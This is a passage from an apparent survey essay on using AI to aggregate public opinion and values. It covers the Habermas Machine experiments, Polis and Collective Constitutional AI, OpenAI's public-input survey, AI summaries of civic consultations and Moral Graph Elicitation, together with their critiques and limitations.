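Sometimes no statement beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then considers chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back to it.

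The researchers chose this method because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. A language model that writes 16 statements may well write two that differ by only a few words. If only first choices counted, supporters of the position they share would divide between the two, and a less popular position could win.

Rankings also give people less reason to exaggerate. An earlier version of the system used scores for how strongly each person would approve of a statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that people could try to gain influence over such a system by exaggerating their likes or dislikes. In a ranking, a passionate first choice counts the same as a mild one. This is a drawback for moral questions, because a mother who dreads a care home counts for no more than a neighbour who finds the idea slightly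 sad.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 UK residents and were the first large test of an AI mediator. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a generous bonus for each statement that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's lead was modest, and professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs, although they would have needed more than the few seconds the machine took.

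The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

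Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, as it would if one group in five moved from three–two to four–one and the rest did not change. In one of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not become less divided.

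The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions with 200 people representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social position and region. Group agreement rose again. The researchers found some evidence that separate groups had moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Since the groups had no contact, they may have been responding to the same good reasons, or to a slant in the machine's writing. The researchers tested for a slant by checking whether people moved towards "yes" more often when more of the statements leaned that way. They found no clear association, though the estimate was positive and a test of this size could have missed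 a small effect.

The statements gave weight to minority opinions at least in proportion to the minority's size. The researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no". On average 29% of a group was in the minority, and the first statement gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. This means that if the majority's opinions sit at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, the statement sits at 0.71. After the critiques the minority's weight rose to 0.36, presumably because the people who disliked the first statement had the most to say about it. The measure is rough, since a person's place on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with the position they reported. Participants were still somewhat more likely to move towards the majority than away from it.

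### What the machine knows about the group

The machine combines five people's positions and reasons into a text that most of them accept. This is good evidence that it can overcome dispersal in a small group, at least for opinions that people can write down. It can also respond to objections, because the revised statement can take up the reasons people give in their critiques.

People rank only a short list of statements, which is chosen using a model's predictions of how they would rank all the candidates. If all five members would have loved a statement but the model predicted otherwise, they never see it. Showing them all 16 candidates, at 126 words each, would mean about 2,000 words of reading before each vote. The predictions seem to work. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity,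 according to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues. The predicting model, which is small and was already dated, did better than a much larger general-purpose model from 2024 because it had trained on people's rankings, which contained information about what people will accept that the larger model lacked.

This makes a little progress on the problem of tacitness. Few people could say in advance which of 16 wordings they would accept, but a model can partly infer this from 65 words they have written and other people's past choices. The 2026 paper warns that language models can be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing participants the model's predictions so that they can correct them, which would replace some predicted votes with real ones.

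The Habermas Machine does not draw out knowledge that people do not realise is relevant. The process includes no questions to participants about what they write, so a developer who thinks of a cache as a matter of storage costs would write a paragraph about storage costs. The machine also supplies no facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed, and the citizens' assembly left out the expert testimony that is normally part of such assemblies. If five people share a false belief about how many asylum seekers arrive each year, their consensus statement can repeat it.

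Someone also has to choose the questions. For the experiments, the researchers wrote 175 example questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 more from them, and removed any that were likely to provoke offensive comments. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that this lets a few designers and a model set the political agenda, but grants that participants could bring their own questions. For a central body, part of the knowledge problem would therefore shift to deciding which questions to ask.

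### Drawing out views or forming new ones

The critique round could help by drawing out views that people already held but had left out of their first paragraph (elicitation), or by helping them form new views (generation in conversation).

Most of the evidence about the critiques fits the idea that they elicit views participants already hold. People who see a statement that leaves out their main worry will say so, which would explain why the minority's weight rises. Participants reported no change in their own view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their original paragraph did. Presumably some had found better words for what they already thought.

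Still, some views did change, and the experiment without a mediator suggests that reading other people's opinions was not enough to change them. The critiques may not have been necessary either. Groups with a human mediator wrote no critiques, and in rounds where they preferred the human's statement, their views converged to a similar degree. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people's views converge because they read a text that combines their positions, whoever writes it.

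A less flattering explanation is that people drift towards whatever summary they read. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on disputed topics. Those who saw an AI-written summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none. If five people each move a little towards the same text, they will converge without having learned anything from one another. Tessler and colleagues tested a related worry and found no link between the share of statements that favoured the majority and the number of people who moved towards it. This counts against mere exposure but does not rule out persuasion by a single well-written statement. They measured views directly after the sessions, so the experiments cannot show whether the changes lasted.

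Other designs use AI to help people think or talk and leave the conversation to them. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot in live chats among four or five people about AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot added an argument that nobody had mentioned, which widened the range of arguments. Such a bot could prompt the developer to think about privacy, but only if the model generates an argument about it.

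*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Before their discussions, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored higher on an index of how well people justify their claims and respect counterarguments. The gain was 0.31 standard deviations over groups that had not reflected and 0.27 over groups whose members had reflected without help. The gain was largest where people disagreed, and chatbot users also reported understanding opposing reasons better. These are modest gains in how people argue, and the index does not measure whether they reach better answers. But the results suggest that AI can help with generation by preparing people for a conversation instead of replacing it.

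### Endorsed and right

In the voting-age example, B won because four of the five people ranked it second and the fifth ranked it first. This shows that the group could accept B, but not that 16-year-olds ought to vote only in local elections. If they have a right to vote in national elections too, A was the correct answer, and the method picked a compromise between A and a mistaken view. The participants in the experiments were all adults, so nobody whose vote was at stake could write a critique.

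People may endorse a statement because they believe it, because they prefer it to the alternatives, or because the process seemed fair. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. Such acceptance is a sensible goal for a mediator, but a central body that wants to know what is right learns less from it than it would from belief.

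Agreement is easiest to distinguish from correctness when a question has a known answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. The AI groups reached full agreement much more often than the human groups had. When Shao altered the puzzle so that the models could not recall its solution, groups of reasoning models agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. This is evidence about models, not people, but anyone who tested a mediator only on simulated participants would overestimate how easily people agree.

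How much the difference matters depends on what moral knowledge is. If a fair settlement is whatever people arrive at by fair means, endorsement after a good process is close to what a central body needs, though it must still establish that the process was good and that everyone affected took part. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what people agree to, endorsement is only evidence for them, and weaker evidence than it looks, because five people who agree after reading the same text have not judged independently.

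The machine doesn't solve the problem of correction in either case. Critiques are useful, but they come only from members of the group, before anyone has lived with the answer. Five landlords could critique, revise and unanimously endorse a rule on tenants' references without hearing from a tenant. Revel and Pénigaud therefore propose treating the outputs of such tools as compasses that suggest directions, and warn against making them binding.

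### A discussion in which nobody meets

The critics' main complaint is that the participants never deliberate with one another. Palomo Hernández counts four occasions on which participants act, two to write and two to evaluate, always alone, so nobody has to defend a claim to someone who rejects it. On this view, the machine treats preferences as existing before deliberation and searches for the text that best satisfies them. In Hayek's terms, it would collect existing knowledge but leave out the process that creates more of it.

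In the 2026 paper, the DeepMind researchers concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust and empathy, and that a policy may fail if its supporters do not trust one another. They reply that people may state unpopular views more honestly in private. Participants also often reported that they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints, and almost never felt pressure to adopt a view. Another reply is that a decision often affects far more people than could fit in one room, so a method that includes many of them may be worth some loss of contact. This is a good reason to use the machine for a city of a million people, but not for five people who could meet.

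Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. Habermas thought that people in a discussion must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will, but he did not claim that they will or should reach it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Volpe makes a similar point. The paper adds that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system has represented what they wrote.

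Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that a session cannot end in disagreement. The 2026 paper describes statements of the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y", and a machine that wrote those would preserve the disagreement. But a ranking nearly always has a winner, even when everyone dislikes every candidate statement. The participants also rated how strongly they endorsed each statement, and a central body would need those ratings to tell a welcome compromise from the least bad option.

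### The "Deliberative Deficit" study

A newer objection concerns the models themselves. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, analysed 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents took part in simulated citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. The main measure was the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. It does not reward agreement. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies, and the index measures whether pairs of people who think alike about the first also think alike about the second. If *c* is the correlation between two people's ratings and *p* the correlation between their rankings, then

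DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs)

Two people whose ratings correlate at 0.8 but whose rankings correlate at only 0.2 score 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.7, their score rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about the considerations as much as they disagree about the policies get the maximum score of 1, because their reasons account for their disagreement.

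Deliberation raised the index by about 0.10 in human assemblies on these topics. The index rose by about 0.03 among AI agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and it fell on contested questions such as a Swedish city's policy on begging. The agents were about as polite as people and gave about as many reasons, but their initial views varied only a third as much. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents profiles based on real participants. Their views then varied more than people's did, but the index did not improve.

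These results do not transfer directly to the Habermas Machine, because the opinions it uses come from people. Flechtner adds that language models struggle to rank options coherently in light of diverse values. But the machine's second model instead predicts a particular person's ranking, and people then check the results by ranking the short list themselves.

Flechtner's other argument is stronger and does not depend on the AI agents. High rankings cannot show whether participants took in one another's reasons or the machine found a wording that nobody minded, so Flechtner calls the 2024 result "underdetermined" and suggests measuring the index in people to find out. The 2026 DeepMind paper predates this study and does not answer it, but it acknowledges that the original design put the fair aggregation of opinions ahead of their substance. A rise in the index would be good evidence of generation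 in conversation, but it would not show that the group's answer was right, because people can be consistently wrong.

### From five people to a thousand

The case for the machine rests more on scale than on its lead over amateur mediators. The political scientist James Fishkin described a trilemma between political equality, mass participation and real deliberation, in which achieving any two seems to rule out the third. Elections count millions of people equally but do not make them deliberate. Online forums allow mass discussion, but organised or well-placed groups can dominate it. Citizens' assemblies give a small group equal voices and time to think, but exclude everyone else. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a consultation on kidney allocation that worked well but took 20 years, and they suggest that AI mediation could ease the trilemma by making deliberation cheap.

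The Habermas Machine's developers have tested it on groups of up to five. They concede that with a thousand people, a machine that seeks endorsement might write something short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether it had made up some of the opinions it reported. Revel and Pénigaud describe an alternative, Generative Social Choice, which produces a slate of statements instead of one. With 100 people and five statements, the aim is that no group of 20 would all prefer the same missing statement to everything on the slate. This protects sizeable minorities from bland compromise, but a central body that needs one rule would still have to choose among the five.

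Tessler and colleagues propose to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then treat the tables as participants and seek agreement by writing a statement for each of ten clusters of tables, then one for all the clusters together. People could inspect all 111 statements, which would make errors easier to find.

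The outcome would depend heavily on whether the first layer's statements keep minority objections. Suppose a town wants to move a bus stop, and one person at every table of ten uses a wheelchair and cannot manage the hill to the new site. If the tables' statements mention the hill, the second layer starts with a concern that all the tables share. If the statements leave it out because only one person at each table raised it, the objection of 100 people disappears before the second layer begins. Critiques gave minorities extra weight in the small groups, which is encouraging, but the layered version needs its own test.

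Layers also don't reduce the work of each participant. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that people must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes AI delegates to do that work. At 15 minutes a question, a town could consult its residents this way about the bus stop, but not about every decision its council makes in a year.

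## Mass voting on short statements in Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

A council could consult a whole town more often if each resident had less to do. Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions, asks people to click "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements that other participants wrote, and lets them add their own. According to Participedia, its developers had in mind the communication problems of the 2009–10 protests in Iran and of Occupy Wall Street in 2011. Taiwan's government later used it to consult the public on regulation, and in 2023 the AI company Anthropic used it to collect principles for training a chatbot.

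### How Polis sorts people into groups

In the procedure that *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes, an organiser writes an open question, such as what should change in the town, and usually adds a few "seed" statements for the first visitors to vote on. Visitors then vote on one statement at a time. They can write new statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, brings together two reasons that Colin Megill, who co-founded the project, has given for this design. The first is that most people on social media read and never write, so far more of them can take part if they only have to click. The second is that without replies, everything people do fits into a table that a machine can analyse.

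The table has a row for each person and a column for each statement, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, then places everyone on a flat map where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm uses the map to sort people into two to five opinion groups.

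None of these steps uses the wording of the statements. If residents who want a cycle lane also tend to want lower library fines, Polis will put them in one group, whether or not the two views have anything to do with each other.

Because participants write the statements, Polis depends less than the Habermas Machine on its organisers knowing what to ask. A resident who knows that the proposed site for a bus stop floods every winter can say so, even if nobody on the council has thought about drainage. She still has to realise that the flooding matters, so Polis would do little for someone like Gogoll's software developer, who never connects the cache with privacy, unless another participant made the connection in a statement. The developer could then vote on it, and people can often recognise a good point they would not have thought of themselves.

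### Agreement across groups

Polis looks for statements that do well in every group. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree, then multiplies the estimates together:

*C* = the product, over all groups, of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Passes count as votes. Suppose a town has one opinion group of 90 people and another of 10, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Total | Score |
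|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 81 | 0.15 |
| B | 60 | 7 | 67 | 0.44 |

Statement A scores 81/92 × 2/12, or about 0.15, and B scores 61/92 × 8/12, or about 0.44. B ranks far above A even though 14 fewer people agree with it. Small and colleagues present this scoring method as protection against a tyranny of the majority.

The added 1 and 2 stop the estimate from jumping to 0 or 1 after a few votes, and they give a group that has not voted an estimate of one half. If only the larger group had voted on A, A would have scored 81/92 × 1/2, which is also about 0.44. An organiser who looked only at the scores could not tell a statement that both groups like from one that the smaller group has never seen.

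A minority also gets this protection only if its members vote alike on many questions. Suppose that 100 residents vote on the earlier plan to move a bus stop to the top of a hill. They form two groups of 50, divided mainly over taxes and parking, and five people in each group use a wheelchair. If those ten vote against the move and everyone else votes for it, the estimate for each group is 46/52 and the plan scores 0.78, so the people who could no longer reach the bus barely affect the result.

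Organisers could define the groups themselves. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) scores each response by the lowest agreement it gets from any group in a chosen set, such as demographic groups. If wheelchair users were one of the groups, the plan would score zero. But the organisers would have to know in advance that wheelchair use matters to where a bus stop goes, which is the sort of thing they hoped to learn from the residents.

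### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic wrote the original list itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI, to find out what the public would write instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that they believe the resulting model was the first language model trained on principles supplied by the public.

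For Collective Constitutional AI, researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had already heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the company's constitution, and reworded them as instructions that began "Choose the response that". The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement to reach.

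*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. A statement needed much more than a simple majority in each group, but a minority scattered across both groups could still be outvoted, as it would have been on the plan to move the bus stop.

About half of the ideas in the public's 75 principles also appeared in the company's constitution. Some of that overlap came from the researchers, who had adapted seven of their 21 seed statements from the company's principles. At least three of those seven, on torture, threats and human rights, ended up in the public constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. The votes show that people endorsed these three ideas, but not that they would have come up with them.

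The public's principles put more weight than the company's on objectivity and impartiality, and they more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The public also asked for responses that are accessible to people with disabilities. The company's constitution had principles against discrimination but none specifically about accessibility. This difference is the clearest sign that the exercise gathered something the company had not thought of, or at least had not written down.

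The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them in conversation found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially for disability. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it was not, while the other model declined to take a view. Public input therefore changed the model's behaviour, mostly in ways that fit the principles. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and some of the differences may be due to chance because they trained only one model on each.

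### What a click leaves out

One of the public's principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, and the company's model wrote one. Probably few participants wanted to ban ghost stories. Some may have been thinking of threats and others of a chatbot that talks about taking over the world, but we can't tell from the votes. Under the public constitution, the model should also prefer whatever is most "convenient", "worthwhile" or "acceptable", or has "the most good qualities". Nearly everyone can agree with such words because each person can decide what they mean.

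The evidence so far is against the implication that a search for agreement across groups will favour vague statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored statements from Polis conversations for ambiguity and found that the vaguer ones did not tend to win more support from both groups. A vague statement may annoy as many people as it reassures. But some vague statements still pass, as "least scary" did, and a central body can't tell from the votes what it should do about them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the principles. Another option is to interview people about what they mean and record it on "values cards".

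The method also discards the questions on which people disagree. One statement asked the AI to put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another asked it to put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither won over both groups, so the constitution leaves them out. Even the principles that passed can conflict. For example, the model should not provide information unless it is confident that the information is valid, but it should also go along with a conversation "without filter". Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. This is a serious loss for a central body, which needs more help with conflicts between things people value than with uncontroversial rules, such as that chatbots should not bully people.

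Some statements also became relevant only later. Moderators deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. AI agents can now send emails, so whether one should report its user to the police has become a practical question. The 2023 constitution doesn't answer it, although at least one participant had proposed an answer.

### A map instead of a verdict

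Small and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They describe Polis as a way to map opinion for other people and institutions to use, and a map does not have to settle anything. The two statements on liberty and the common good are useless as principles, but it is useful to know that they divided people when most statements about chatbots did not. A council that learns where its residents disagree, and how many are on each side, knows more than one that has only a list of popular statements.

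The criticism applies when an organisation treats the highest-scoring statements as a decision. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses the term "bridging hypothesis" for the idea behind this, that the public's collective will consists of what different groups all approve. This is doubtful as a general rule. If one group wants to keep a cruel practice and another wants to abolish it, the statements both support will leave the practice alone.

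Taiwan has mostly used Polis as one step in a longer process. Volunteers built vTaiwan, a public consultation platform, after the digital minister called for one. Its participants used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber and Airbnb, and later topics included online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Small and colleagues report that half of Taiwan's citizens have subscribed to Join, the government's successor platform, which also includes Polis.

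A more recent vTaiwan consultation, on the regulation of AI, shows how a map of opinion can help organisers choose what to discuss. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how the organisers first collected votes on Polis and then held a workshop on the five statements that had divided people most. Average opinion on one of them moved from −0.17, slightly against, to 0.69, clearly in favour. If the organisers had stopped at the votes, they would have recorded a mild rejection of a statement that people supported after discussing it. This is some evidence of generation in conversation, though the conversation took place in person, after Polis had identified what was worth discussing. People who give up a day for a workshop may also not be typical of those who voted online, so the voters as a whole might have moved less.

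The opinion maps that Polis produces can also be hard to interpret. Connor reports that Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, tried Polis once and gave it up. The software had labelled a set of statements as consensus, but his members could see no connection between them and did not know what they were supposed to have agreed on. He concluded that consensus requires people to meet. This is one association's experience of one trial, but it follows from Polis's design, which groups people by their votes without using the meaning of the statements. Somebody has to interpret the results, which is a lot of work in a large consultation.

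### Global Dialogues and OpenAI's survey

The Collective Intelligence Project has since taken its work beyond the United States with Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI. The pilot put forty questions to 1,200 people in 68 countries. The organization's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) puts the cost at between a tenth and a hundredth of that of traditional methods, such as in-person deliberative polls, which cost $1–2 million each. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that it held six dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, and lists Meta, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that used the findings.

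The figures show how much can depend on the wording of a question. *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, gives a figure of 37% when the comparison is with people's government representatives. The two figures may come from different dialogues with different participants, or people may think less of their local councillors. Either way, a reader who saw only one figure would be misled about how many people would trust a machine to decide for them.

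The project planned to add panels in 2026, questioning the same people repeatedly. This would be a step towards correcting mistaken expectations, because people who welcomed a chatbot's advice one year could report the next whether they regretted following it. A single round of voting records only what they expected.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) avoided some of the vagueness of short statements by asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot responses. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy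 theories.

Ranking four responses to a request for a scary story shows fairly clearly what a person thinks about scary stories, but someone must then work out a general rule from thousands of such rankings. OpenAI tried this both with a reasoning model and with a researcher who read the explanations. In one case, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the 80% agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec.

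OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company kept the final decision and did not ask the participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant. Its caution was partly justified, because a person who judges one reply at a time has no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received similar replies, for instance in a campaign of political persuasion. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in this kind of public input.

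### What AI summaries drop

Governments have started to use AI to interpret public input. The largest example comes from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where Warren County's government was planning for the year 2050. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* reports that nearly 8,000 people, about one resident in ten, used Polis in February and March 2025. They posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini model, then sorted the ideas by theme and measured how much agreement each had attracted. It did in minutes what would have taken a team of people days or weeks. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the resulting report, which had 12 topics and 70 subtopics, as part of the groundwork for its planning.

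The 8,000 participants cast a million votes, or about 125 each, so the average participant voted on roughly 3% of the ideas. Each idea still received about 250 votes, enough for a fair estimate of its popularity among participants. But hardly anyone can have read all the ideas, so almost everyone, including the officials, depended on the summary.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools can organise thousands of contributions and still preserve minority positions that would otherwise be lost. Its examples include vTaiwan and Engaged California, a state programme that first consulted people about rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. The best direct test of the claim about minority positions is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Contributors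 had said whether they thought their own view was a minority one, and every model tested represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The models were also sensitive to the order in which they received the opinions.

Newer models may do better, but part of the problem is that a summary is short. If 970 people complain about traffic and 30 about a landlord who ignores mould, a one-page summary that mentions the mould must leave out something about the traffic. Leaving out the mould instead can be the wrong choice for a central body, which probably knew about the traffic already. Votes can help, because an unusual statement that both groups support will score well even if few people thought of writing it. But the summary has to be based on those scores, not just on how often a topic came up.

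Summaries can also lose the part of a complaint that someone could act on. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes an experiment by Polis and Anthropic researchers using an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green, from 2018. They asked Anthropic's model Claude to summarise the residents' comments and then, from its own summary, to write new statements likely to win consensus. Connor compares the results with the statements that residents had supported. Residents had voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, and 612 to 29 for better traffic flow, "especially on Scottsville Road". Claude wrote instead that "access to healthcare and economic opportunity is important for any community", leaving out both the suspicion of corruption and the road.

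Connor attributes this to treating agreement as a pattern for a machine to find. A simpler explanation is the order of the steps. Claude's summary included the fact that people agreed about traffic, but not what they had agreed on or which streets they meant. Even a model that wrote better sentences could not recover Scottsville Road from a summary that had left it out. The remedy is to link each statement in the summary to the original comments and votes, so that an official who reads that residents are worried about traffic can see which road they meant.

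Contributors could also check the summary themselves. The researchers behind the 2018 experiment proposed putting Claude's statements back into Polis for people to vote on, which would take each participant only a few clicks. They did not test the idea on residents of Bowling Green. They also thought organisers would have to tell participants that some statements came from a machine. These votes would show whether people accept what the summary includes. Claude's statement might well have passed, because almost everyone accepts that healthcare is important. To find out what is missing, an organiser would have to ask each contributor whether the summary contains her point. The woman who wrote about the mould could easily answer that, but she could not judge whether the summary is fair to everyone else, because she has seen only a small share of what they wrote.

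## Interviews about values in Moral Graph Elicitation

A vote on a short statement doesn't show what people meant, but an interviewer can ask them. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews each participant about choices they have made, and participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* as a way to decide how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, because they wanted something more definite than Polis statements.

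### From a slogan to a values card

Each participant starts with a question someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The participant says what the chatbot should take into account, usually as a goal, a rule or a slogan. The interviewer, which runs on GPT-4, then turns to the participant's own life. It may ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant last faced such a choice, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

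The answers yield a list of what the person looks for when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues keep only the items that the person sees as part of living well. For example, someone who wants to reconnect with an old friend over dinner needs a restaurant that is open and would like one that suits an intimate conversation. Only the second reflects what friendship means to her.

The interviewer puts the remaining items on a values card, with a title, a short summary and a few lines on what to attend to. This format separates values that share a name. Three people who value honesty would get different cards if one looks for weaknesses in her own evidence, another chooses words that the listener cannot misread, and a third notices whether what he says feels true to him. The system merges cards that describe the same value, so some participants see a card first written for somebody else and say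 whether it fits.

Moral Graph Elicitation gets closer to tacit knowledge than other methods that work by asking, because people who cannot explain how they judge can often say what they pay attention to. A nurse who just knows that a patient is frightened may realise, when asked about a particular night, that she was watching his hands. Her values card would tell a new nurse to watch a patient's hands, but not how to recognise fear in them. The interview would do less for Gogoll's software developer, because he would truthfully report that he pays attention to storage costs.

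### What makes one value wiser than another

When cards conflict, a chatbot needs some further way to decide what to do. Klingefjord and colleagues reject three common ways of combining them: voting for the most popular value, averaging, and bridging between groups, as Polis does. They argue that people often disagree because they live in different circumstances, and that all three methods lose information about which value suits which circumstance. People also learn, as new parents and new doctors do when they come to see things they had overlooked. A method that favours what most people think today would therefore choose "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

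The alternative draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Taylor argued that we can compare moral outlooks without a final standard, such as the greatest total happiness, by asking whether moving from one to the other corrects an error or fills a gap. He called such a move an epistemic gain. Chang argued that when two values conflict, a more comprehensive value can sometimes include both and show when each should come first. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of respect for the person one is talking to, which might reconcile honesty and tact.

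Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas in a definition. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B. This might be because A makes clear what was important about B all along, or because A balances B against other things that matter.

To collect such judgements, GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story, the narrator believes in discipline and sticks to exhausting routines, until a chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy reading. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a better route to achievement. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most participants agree and few think the reverse, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second and labels it with a context,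 such as "when motivation is an issue". The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

A chatbot could consult the graph throughout a conversation. It would identify the context, look up the highest-scoring value for that context and use the lines on that value's card to choose a reply. If a parent who had asked for advice began to panic, the context would change and a different card would apply.

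### A popular value that loses

The scores come from PageRank, the algorithm with which Google first ranked web pages. A page does well if pages that themselves do well link to it. In a simple version, each value starts with 1 point and also receives 0.85 times the score of every value with an arrow pointing to it. (The figure of 0.85 is conventional, and a value with several outgoing arrows divides its contribution among them.)

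Suppose 100 people consider what a chatbot should tell a man whose mother can no longer cope alone but refuses to leave her home. They come up with four values and judge "follow her wishes" wiser than both "keep her safe" and "spare the family", and "find out what she dreads" wiser than "follow her wishes".

| Value | People who named it | Arrows received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her safe | 45 | 0 | 1 |
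| Spare the family | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow her wishes | 22 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Find out what she dreads | 8 | 1 | 3.3 |

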